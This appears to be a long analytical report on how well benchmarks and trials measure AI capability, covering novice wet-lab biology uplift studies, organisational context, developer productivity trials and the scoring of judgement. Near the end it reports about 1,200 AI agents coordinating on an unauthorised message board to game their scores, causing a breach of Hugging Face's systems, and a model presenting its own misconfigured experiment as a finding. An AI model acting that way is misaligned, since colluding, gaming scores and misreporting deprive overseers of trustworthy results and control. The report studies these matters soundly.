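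If a model can answer a written question by itself, a novice can do well by copying its answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices sometimes made the answers worse. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out the model's advice, so copying an answer is not enough.

### Novices in the laboratory

In a small initial pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience. All ten had internet access, and five also had OpenAI's o1. Three of the five with o1 completed a three-day procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 had made no difference, a gap at least this favourable to it would still occur by chance about a quarter of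 the time.

The pilot's most useful finding may be an anecdote from its preparation. The researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling volunteers to press a red button. The advice sounded practical, but the equipment had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the problem, although users then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial by the research non-profit Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. After giving everyone four hours of training in using language models, they randomly assigned 76 people to a group with only the internet and 77 to a group that also had the latest models from OpenAI,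 Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the usual safety classifiers.

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success at all three "core" tasks, which together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The table gives the success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

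| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5%** | **7%** |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by about three quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half. Three more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to about 1.4.

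The models looked more helpful on partial progress. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. But Hong and colleagues also estimated the effect on overall progress in each task, and the probability that it was positive ranged from 81% to 96%.

The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Its higher success rate was just short of statistically significant among all participants, but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. With so many comparisons, one such result could be due to chance.

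After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The benefit is most likely modest, though there may be none, and a very large one is unlikely for novices like these using models from that summer.

This result surprised most forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 of them before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, while forecasters chosen for their past accuracy predicted 8% and 16%. The samples are small, but an expert who no longer notices what a beginner lacks would overestimate in this way, and Collins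 describes this failure to notice as a source of relational tacit knowledge.

### Why the written and physical results disagree

Hong and colleagues think part of the gap may exist because written questions overstate how much a model helps in practice. An expert who writes a VCT question has already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant facts and described them in the right vocabulary. A novice has to do all of that before asking a model, and then recognise a wrong answer.

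The participants' opinions fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. Professionals may face a similar limit. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

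However, lack of manual skill explains less of the failure than one might expect. Without any AI, 55% of the internet group managed to grow cells, which should have been hard for beginners because it depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye. The AI group did slightly worse than the internet group only at assembling DNA, a task that begins with planning on a computer.

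*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the AI group's conversations and notebooks to find what went wrong in that task. In the original analysis, 56 people appeared to have chosen the right materials and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested a lack of hand skill. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people went into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and the 12 successes are 41% of that group, about twice the rate implied by the original count.

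Models had often given wrong advice at the planning stage, so some of the failure that looked like poor hands-on skill was due to the models. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people who plan well may also be better at the hands-on work.

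This finding weakens the claim that physical skill was the main obstacle. It also shows that a model could beat most virologists on the VCT and still give bad advice on a written part of the same kind of work. The VCT may not have covered that sort of planning well enough, or the novices may have asked poor questions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed badly on poorly written prompts.

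The other explanation is that the trial understated what models can do. It was too small, because Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and the actual rates were far lower. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that there was no difference.

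The participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and some barely used the models at all. Zhang and colleagues found that models often did better alone, which supports this view. But heavier users in the trial were not clearly more successful at growing cells. They may not have been more skilled at using the models, so this leaves open whether better training would have helped.

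The work was easier in some ways than it would be outside the trial, because the researchers provided the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't require participants to join the steps into one continuous project. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world.

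The models used in the trial are now old. Righetti counted four launches of leading models while it was running, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift, but better advice in a replayed conversation doesn't show that participants would do better in the lab. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey gave a median prediction of 7% for the AI group in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Their original forecasts had been much too high, and they may now have overcorrected.

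Officials therefore claim too much if they cite the trial as proof that AI can't help novices in a laboratory, or the VCT as proof that it can. The trial is the better evidence about novices in mid-2025. The best available estimate is that the models of late 2026 help novices more than their predecessors did, by an unknown amount.

### Was it tacit knowledge at all?

If know-how fits in a question with an answer key, someone has put it into words. Collins allows for this, because in his account knowledge can be tacit at one moment and explicit at another. The virologists who wrote the VCT made explicit what people usually learn from an experienced colleague. The test therefore covers what was relational tacit knowledge until they wrote it down.

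A high score is still important, because a novice without an experienced colleague can now ask a model some of the questions that only such a colleague could have answered. Models may also help write down more of this knowledge. In an experiment from *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), models turned the unspoken know-how of expert tutors into written guidelines, which novice tutors then used to respond to students' mistakes.

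A question set can't test somatic knowledge in the same way. It can show whether a model can describe a technique, but only a physical trial can show whether the description helps someone perform it. A name such as "practical virology" can lead readers to overlook this difference. Test designers could reduce the confusion by stating which kind of knowledge their questions cover. They could also give models the vague, incomplete questions that beginners ask, as well as the precise ones that experts write.

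Question sets used to be most useful for ruling out risk. When models scored well below experts, a company had some reason to believe the models couldn't give a novice expert help. Righetti points out that this argument no longer works for most biology benchmarks, since models now outscore the experts. A high score leaves the practical risk uncertain, and a company that can't rule it out may add safeguards as a precaution.

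Righetti proposes running physical trials about twice a year to check what the scores mean, with cheaper question sets for each new model in between. He puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, the predecessor of LABBench2. Staff are a bigger obstacle than money, as the trial took four people more than a year. He also limits the proposal to models whose release a company can at least partly reverse, because tighter safeguards come too late if a trial reveals a problem after anyone can download the model.

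Even regular trials of this design would leave out collective knowledge. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging and had participants work without human guidance. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the models, but it prevented participants from learning a laboratory's standards by working alongside its members. To find out whether an AI system can learn such standards, researchers would have to place it in a working team for months and ask the team whether they trust its judgement.

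## Work that depends on its organisation and setting

A capable newcomer can fail for lack of local knowledge in an office as well as in a laboratory. The hardest part of an office job may be finding out which document is current and who has the right to decide. *Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) separates this difficulty from the difficulty of the task itself, and argues that the best-known benchmarks hardly test it.

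### Technical and organisational difficulty

In the main example, a company has just merged with another, and someone in human resources has to determine the service date for a group of employees, the date from which the company counts their employment. This is trivial with all the facts in hand. But the facts may be spread across a staff handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources may contradict each other or be confidential, and because there is a deadline, it matters whom to ask first.

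*Technical task difficulty* is how hard a task is for someone who already has the goal, the inputs and the authority to act. *Organisational task difficulty* arises when the worker has to find those things, reconcile them or get them from other people. Either can be high while the other is low. An engineer with a complete specification may face a very hard problem but need nobody's help. Giving a routine dose of medicine is simple, but a nurse can't do it until a physician has ordered the dose and a pharmacist has checked it.

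Barres and colleagues use organisation theory to divide organisational difficulty into six dimensions. The table applies them to the merger, with some invented details. The last column shows how many of 522 prominent benchmarks are claimed to include each dimension.

| Dimension | What it covers | In the merger | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | Whether the work depends on other activities | Payroll can't calculate pensions until the dates are ready | 19 |
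| Information structure | Where the knowledge is, and whether sources agree | The handbook and the merger agreement give different rules | 66 |
| Authority structure | Who may request, decide, approve or overrule | A lawyer has to approve the rule before anyone applies it | 27 |
| Temporal structure | Deadlines, delays and the order of steps | The consultant takes a week to reply | 34 |
| Incentive structure | Whether people want the same thing, and what they gain or lose | An earlier date helps the employee and costs the company money | 44 |
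| Environmental dynamism | Whether conditions change during the work | The two companies amend the agreement halfway through | 45 |

The number of people involved in a task is a poor guide to how hard it is to organise. Fifty people who work separately may need less coordination than two who depend on each other's work.

### How benchmarks remove the setting

A benchmark version of the merger task might include the relevant clause of the agreement and the employees' start dates, leaving little more than arithmetic. Most benchmarks simplify work in this way. The prompt states the goal, and the model either receives the information it needs or can look it up. Nobody has to approve what the model does, and often only the model's own actions change the test environment.

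A constant setting keeps scores comparable and helps researchers isolate technical ability. Some benchmarks add colleagues or customers played by language models, but researchers don't yet know whether these simulated people are adequate substitutes for real ones.

To find out how common the omission is, Barres and colleagues collected benchmarks from two public indices, papers that leading conferences had singled out, and AI companies' documentation of their models. They then used Claude Opus 5.5 to check each benchmark's paper for the six dimensions, requiring a verbatim quotation for every positive result. Of the 522 benchmarks, 60% had papers that mentioned at least one dimension, but only 118 (23%) claimed to include one in the test, and only 16% reported a separate result for one. Many benchmark designers evidently know about these conditions but leave them out of their tests.

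The benchmarks that do include these structures mostly use simple versions. All 27 with an authority structure rely on formal authority, which in 11 of them is a written policy that the model must follow. In a real office, though, the person with the formal right to decide may accept the advice of someone who knows more. Only 4 of the 66 benchmarks with an information structure have colleagues who hold knowledge needed for the task, and only 2 include tacit knowledge.

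Coverage is improving. Of the benchmarks published before 2023, 1 in 49 claimed any of the six dimensions, compared with 42 of the 129 published in 2026. Barres and colleagues also examined 523 conference benchmarks that looked organisational or used games, and 77% claimed at least one. Tests of organisational difficulty therefore exist, but officials who follow only the prominent benchmarks will see few of them.

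Two of the four authors, Victor Barres and Aden Barton, work for Mercor, which has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Mercor builds tests of professional work, the *APEX Benchmarks*, with its own experts and promotes them to potential partners. If the prominent benchmarks omit an important ability, someone will have to build new ones. Outsiders can easily check the positive results using the required quotations. The negative results are less certain, because a benchmark may include a condition that its paper never describes.

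### Developers on their own projects

Field experiments avoid the problem by studying people in their usual setting. METR ran one with software developers, who often know things about a project that aren't in its documentation. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes.

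The developers listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do, averaging two hours each. For each task, a random draw with even odds then determined whether they could use AI. Because the developers had defined the tasks in advance, they couldn't appear more productive by splitting one job into several. When they used AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

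Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The gap between how fast people felt they worked and how fast they actually worked may matter more to governments than the slowdown, which was measured with models that are now old. A ministry that asks its staff how much time an AI tool saves is relying on the same kind of impressions, which in this trial were wrong even about whether AI saved any time.

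Becker and colleagues studied screen recordings and considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, finding evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting, and evidence against six. They warned that other developers or later models might well get different results. Earlier experiments with artificial tasks had found large gains, including a 56% speedup among developers who built a basic web server. That task requires no knowledge of an existing project, and similar code is probably common in training data. The earlier experiments also used different people and tools, so the contrast is consistent with context having slowed the experienced developers but doesn't prove it.

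METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. For the ten returning developers, AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. METR believes the true speedup was probably larger, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

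The main problem was that developers had come to rely on AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran AI agents in the background while they did something else, which made their hours hard to count.

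Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 4 hours out of 20, or 20%. If the developer withholds those four tasks from the trial, the trial will measure no saving.

METR is considering other designs, each with a weakness. If every developer did the same fixed tasks, nobody could hold any back, but most would no longer be working on a project they knew well. If METR assigned each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, even more people might refuse to take part. The more useful AI becomes, the harder it will be to recruit people who will work without it.

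Counting output isn't a good alternative. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but METR researcher Kwa (2026) notes that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job.

### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, its 240 projects came from freelancers on Upwork and include architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI system receives the client's brief and files. Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation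 rate* is the share of projects that pass.

When the index launched in October 2025, the best system had an automation rate of 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then.

Part of the sixfold rise came from better test conditions rather than better models. In the July tests, each system had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that reviewed the work and sent it back for correction. The budget per project rose from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. These changes probably made the later scores better estimates of what a well-equipped user could achieve.

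People have to do the scoring. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to deliver an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that human judges passed. The Center also found that success rates did not fall as projects got longer, so a time horizon would describe this work poorly.

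These are real commissions, but they involve little organisational difficulty. Scale Labs left out projects that required direct contact with the client, and Barres and colleagues found no claim that the index measures any of their six dimensions. Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6% of the failures at launch and incomplete work in 35.7%. A low automation rate is therefore evidence of technical weakness, but little evidence of how AI would perform inside an organisation.

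A high rate wouldn't settle that either, because a freelancer also has to find out what the client wants. Brand and Burnham reviewed this index and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has scored 75.5% on one of the other two, Mercor's APEX-Agents. An official who saw only that score would form a very different impression of AI at work from one who saw only the Remote Labor Index.

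### Foreign policy

Diplomats face every kind of organisational difficulty in the table, and foreign governments may also be trying to mislead them. Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that AI is entering this work before researchers have developed good public tests for it. The possible moves in a negotiation are almost unlimited, and states can even negotiate away the rules. Because governments hide what they want, experts may still disagree years later about whether a concession was necessary. Success is also hard to define for a government that wants security, trade and re-election at once.

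To see how much public research exists, Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records from AI research and related fields, published between 2018 and April 2026. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords and had GPT-5.5 classify the most promising candidates. This produced 413 papers on evaluating or governing AI in broadly related areas, 310 of them on cyber or information operations and 85 on negotiation in general. A manual check left only 12 that dealt with foreign policy itself. Seven of those tested AI in strategy games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. The other five had real-world subjects, such as the risk that language models would escalate a military crisis.

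Pozniak and Sania calculate that 12 papers are about 0.015% of the records. This percentage is hard to interpret because the records cover AI research on every subject and there is no equivalent figure for, say, medicine or tax. The count could also be too low. They checked 500 rejected records and found no missed foreign-policy papers, but with a sample of that size, there could still be more than 400 among all the rejected records. Their keyword search did find all 17 of the relevant papers they had chosen to test it, which is more reassuring. The study is good evidence of a gap in public research but weak evidence about what governments know, because governments and their suppliers may have run secret tests.

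The games are a limited substitute for real diplomacy. The board game Diplomacy has fixed rules and a winner, while a real agreement has to be approved by a legislature and several ministries and then last for years.

Pozniak and Sania propose starting with the work a foreign ministry needs to do and dividing it into limited tasks. For each task, researchers would write a "task card" that sets out the scenario, the human official's role and the scoring method. If the task is to monitor whether a country is complying with an agreement, for example, a test could check whether the system cites its sources correctly, notices when they conflict and refers unresolved questions to a person. An accountable official would still combine the results and make the decision. Researchers would also compare the ministry's existing process with people working alone, AI working alone and the two working together.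 They would restrict access to tests that could expose weaknesses.

Task cards make testing possible partly by supplying the context, as ordinary benchmarks do. A system could pass every test and still leave a ministry worse off, for instance if officials stopped reading the embassy reports that used to alert them to gaps in the evidence. Only the comparison with the existing process could reveal this, but that comparison is also the hardest part of the proposal to carry out, since a ministry can't go through the same crisis both with and without AI.

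### Is context only a matter of access?

People who expect rapid progress may object that missing context is a temporary problem. New employees also start without it, and METR's contractors fixed the same software much more slowly than its maintainers, but not necessarily because they were worse programmers. An AI agent connected to an organisation's email, records and approval system can read more in an hour than a newcomer reads in months. If the objection is right, tests that withhold context underestimate AI, and their results could go out of date as soon as an organisation grants access.

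Recent tests at Epoch AI, a research institute, suggest that access is only part of the answer. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of the institute's regular work, including tasks that required gathering context. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, whereas an Epoch designer made a simple one. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the newer models also fell short of the employee standard.

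Not all of these failures came from a lack of context. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented this as a finding about the models. More access would not have fixed this poor experimental judgement. Epoch has handed part of one task, making basic charts, to Fable 5.1 because it usually gets them right at the first attempt.

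METR's trials also point towards ability. In early 2025, the developers were slower with AI tools, even though the tools could already search and edit a project's files. METR believes AI was speeding developers up by the end of the year. If so, better models and tools probably explain more of the change than new access to what the maintainers knew. That would mean the limit was partly one of ability and was not permanent.

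An agent may know the right answer and have every file, yet lack the authority to approve a payment. Only a manager or a legislature can change that. Barres and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent's ability to work within an organisation from its willingness to respect the rules. They cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attempt to game their scores, which led to a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems. The agents broke the rules, but they showed more ability to organise themselves than most benchmarks could have detected.

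An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the information and access an AI system receives while keeping its task and its authority to act the same. In the merger example, one version would give the system a brief containing every relevant fact. A second would give it access to all the company's records and let it message staff, but leave it to work out what it needed. A third would give it only the access that the company gives AI systems today.

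| Complete brief | Full access | Today's access | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The task itself |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Ability to find and use context |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Access |

Skilled people who are new to the company should try the same versions. If they also fail with full access, the task may require more time in the company than the test allows, and the researchers could repeat the test after a month to see whether the people or the AI system had learned more. Barres and colleagues recommend this kind of design, and τ²-bench, a 2025 customer-service benchmark with Barres as first author, already applies it to one dimension. Success dropped substantially when the AI agent had to guide a customer through the steps instead of carrying them out alone.

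When a government should repeat its tests depends on whether the model lacks ability or access. If it lacks ability, the time to test again is when a better model comes out. If it lacks access, an agency's assessment could become outdated the day its IT department connects the existing model to its records.

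## Judgement, and the problem of scoring it

An AI system with every record and permission it needs will still make decisions that are hard to score, such as which method a research agency should back or whether a legal memo is good enough to send. Testers can compare the system's answer with an expert's, but the expert may be wrong, and a second expert may disagree with both.

### Why a good decision is hard to recognise

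The outcome of a decision takes time to arrive and depends partly on luck. Suppose a skilled research manager picks the better of two projects 60% of the time, while someone who guesses does so 50% of the time. Telling them apart reliably from their results would take about 200 decisions, or twenty years for a manager who makes ten a year. An AI system could make all 200 choices in an afternoon, but the projects would still take years to finish.

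Testers who can't wait for outcomes ask experts instead. When two experts disagree, one may have made a mistake, in which case a third opinion can help, or they may have different priorities. If two reviewers are comparing road plans, and one cares most about cost and the other about safety, asking ten more will show which view is more common but not which plan is better.

Experts also use standards that nobody has written down. For example, a good briefing for a minister leaves out what the minister already knows, and an experienced official does this without thinking of it as a rule. People often notice these standards only when a piece of work breaks one, so a marking guide written in advance will probably miss some.

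### Why training favours checkable work

The same difficulty affects how developers train models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model tries a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. This suits mathematics and coding because a computer can check an answer in seconds. Marking 100,000 policy memos for training, at an hour each, would take an expert about fifty years of full-time work.

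Epoch AI found evidence on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, that AI progress had sped up. Its researchers warn that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check. They saw no acceleration on another measure, WeirdML V2, possibly because developers had not focused their training on that kind of test. They also had only about a year of earlier data for it, too little to be confident.

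Two projects from Anthropic's fellowship programme show how much a clear measure of success can matter. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in other models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and checked the result on safety benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. The gains also held on larger models and on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, so the agents had probably done more than exploit quirks in the tests.

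In the other project, models did worse than human researchers at choosing the better of two research proposals without a benchmark. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a pseudonymous post (frmsaul, 2026), uses the term "number-go-up tasks" for work that has a benchmark. People can hand these tasks to AI because anyone can measure the result, but someone still has to decide which numbers are worth raising.

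### Automatic tests and marking guides

Even in software, an automatic test covers only part of what makes work good. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two of the open-source projects in its trial of developers. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. METR ran the model's code against the original human programmers' tests, which the model couldn't see. The code passed 38% of the time, with an interval from 19% to 57%.

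The researchers then read 15 of the submissions and marked each one on five criteria. METR counted a submission as ready for the project to accept only if it passed all five, and none did.

| Fault | Among 11 submissions that failed the tests | Among 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
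| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the core function worked, but little evidence about the other four points. The code still had some value. METR estimated very roughly that a person would need 26 minutes to finish a passing submission, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole task.

Four passing submissions are too few for a reliable rate. A project that would accept half of such code would still have a one in sixteen chance of rejecting four in a row. In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the code that passes SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. Four maintainers reviewed 296 submissions, according to a summary on daily.dev, a site for developers. They also reviewed human-written solutions, which let METR correct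 for how strict and inconsistent the reviewers were. For example, if maintainers accept only 70% of good human solutions, a 35% acceptance rate for AI is half the human rate.

METR doesn't treat this as a fixed limit on what AI can do. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their code after feedback. Projects with looser standards might also have accepted more of the code.

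The five points in METR's 2025 review are a simple *marking guide*, a list of criteria that puts some unwritten standards in writing. METR acknowledges that its list may have missed other faults. The score also depends on how testers combine the points. If a system meets each of five criteria 80% of the time, independently, its average mark is 80%, but only 33% of its work meets all five. Epoch found that the best models met 65% of its criteria for an employee's work. This figure is also an average, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the work was ready to use.

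### Blind comparison and AI graders

Experts who can't write down what good work requires may still recognise the better of two examples. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, relies on this ability. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same field are shown a human's work and an AI system's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie.

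At launch, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. That figure is now a year old, and companies have since released much stronger models.

A preference can combine very different qualities. OpenAI noted that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, including slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. The overall score doesn't show this difference, which would matter a lot to a hospital. GDPval also gives the model its instructions and files at the start, so it leaves out most of the organisational difficulty of real jobs.

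Expert comparison is slow and expensive, so OpenAI also built an AI grader to predict which piece of work the experts would prefer. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. If AI graders were good enough, they could supply the verdicts developers need to train models on judgement-heavy tasks. METR considers this an important open question because the answer affects whether weak judgement will remain a bottleneck.

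Goodhart's law would apply again if models were trained on such verdicts. A model rewarded for scoring well with an AI grader will learn the grader's blind spots along with its good advice. The Center for AI Safety found large blind spots in its automated judge of freelance projects.

### What 71% agreement means

Imagine that one of two pieces of work really is better, and that each grader independently picks it with probability *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

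*agreement = p² + (1 − p)²*

Setting this equal to 0.71 gives a *p* of about 0.82, which means a typical grader would be wrong almost one time in five. Even a perfect judge would agree with such a grader only about 82% of the time, so nobody should expect an AI grader to reach 100% agreement.

The formula also makes OpenAI's AI grader look further from the human graders, because a 5-point gap in agreement becomes a gap of nearly 8 points in accuracy. To agree 66% of the time with a human grader who is right 82% of the time, the AI grader has to be right about 75% of the time.

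Mistakes by graders also pull the results of a comparison towards 50%. If the AI's work is truly better in a share *w* of cases, then:

*share of verdicts for the AI = w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)*

| Cases in which the AI's work is truly better | Verdicts for the AI, with *p* = 0.82 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 76% |
| 100% | 82% |

Weak systems therefore look better than they are, and strong systems look worse. This is a serious problem for claims of human-level judgement, because a system that equals the experts would score 50%, but so would any system if the graders were guessing. A company could report a tie with human professionals when its graders couldn't tell good work from bad.

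Testers can check for this by adding beginners' work to the comparison. If graders prefer an experienced lawyer's memo to a first-year student's 90% of the time, a tie between the lawyer and an AI system is strong evidence of the system's skill, but it is weak evidence if they prefer the lawyer's memo only 55% of the time.

Panels of graders help too. If three graders are each right 82% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 92% of the time. But experts often share training and habits, so their mistakes may not be independent. Two graders who always choose the longer report will agree every time, but if length is unrelated to quality, each will be right only half the time. High agreement can therefore overstate accuracy. If there is no right answer because the experts value different things, *p* has no meaning and agreement shows only how widely people share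 a preference.

GDPval's graders can call a tie, which the two-way formula leaves out, so these figures are an illustration and not a correction to OpenAI's results.

### METR's judgement tasks

METR had seen signs of weak judgement before its November update. In June, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5, which completed some software tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously tested. But on an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. A progress report from the same month, also by METR (2026), describes eight open-ended challenges, including working out how to imitate sunlight. AI agents were much weaker on the challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or a sense of what an opponent would do, yet they could recreate complex programs that would take a person weeks.

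Kinniment and colleagues warn in the full title of their November post that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one of the post's new tasks, models designed evaluations for METR's own research, and METR staff scored the designs. METR badly needs this work because it is short of hard tests, and its staff are well placed to judge it.

The results seem contradictory at first. Newsroom America reports that staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that none was good enough for METR to use. But both quote METR's rating of Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago.

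Both statements can be true if the bar is lower than the standard for an evaluation that METR would run. In that case, the rating is evidence of improvement within a year, but the lack of usable designs is evidence that the improvement hasn't yet saved METR any work, so reporting only one of these findings would be misleading.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a test of this type, *Language Model Conceptual Argumentation* (LMCA), on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September (METR, 2026). According to *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026), Redwood Research, a non-profit organisation, collected more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety for the test. Experts score each argument, the model does the same, and the test measures how closely the scores match.

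Models have improved steadily on LMCA. Todd calculates that they will match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. But LMCA treats the experts' scores as correct, so a model loses marks for noticing a flaw the experts missed. This matters more as models approach the experts' level.

Faisal adds that METR has only a few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. Measuring a time horizon also requires deciding whether each attempt succeeded, so it doesn't solve this problem.

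### Choosing between research proposals

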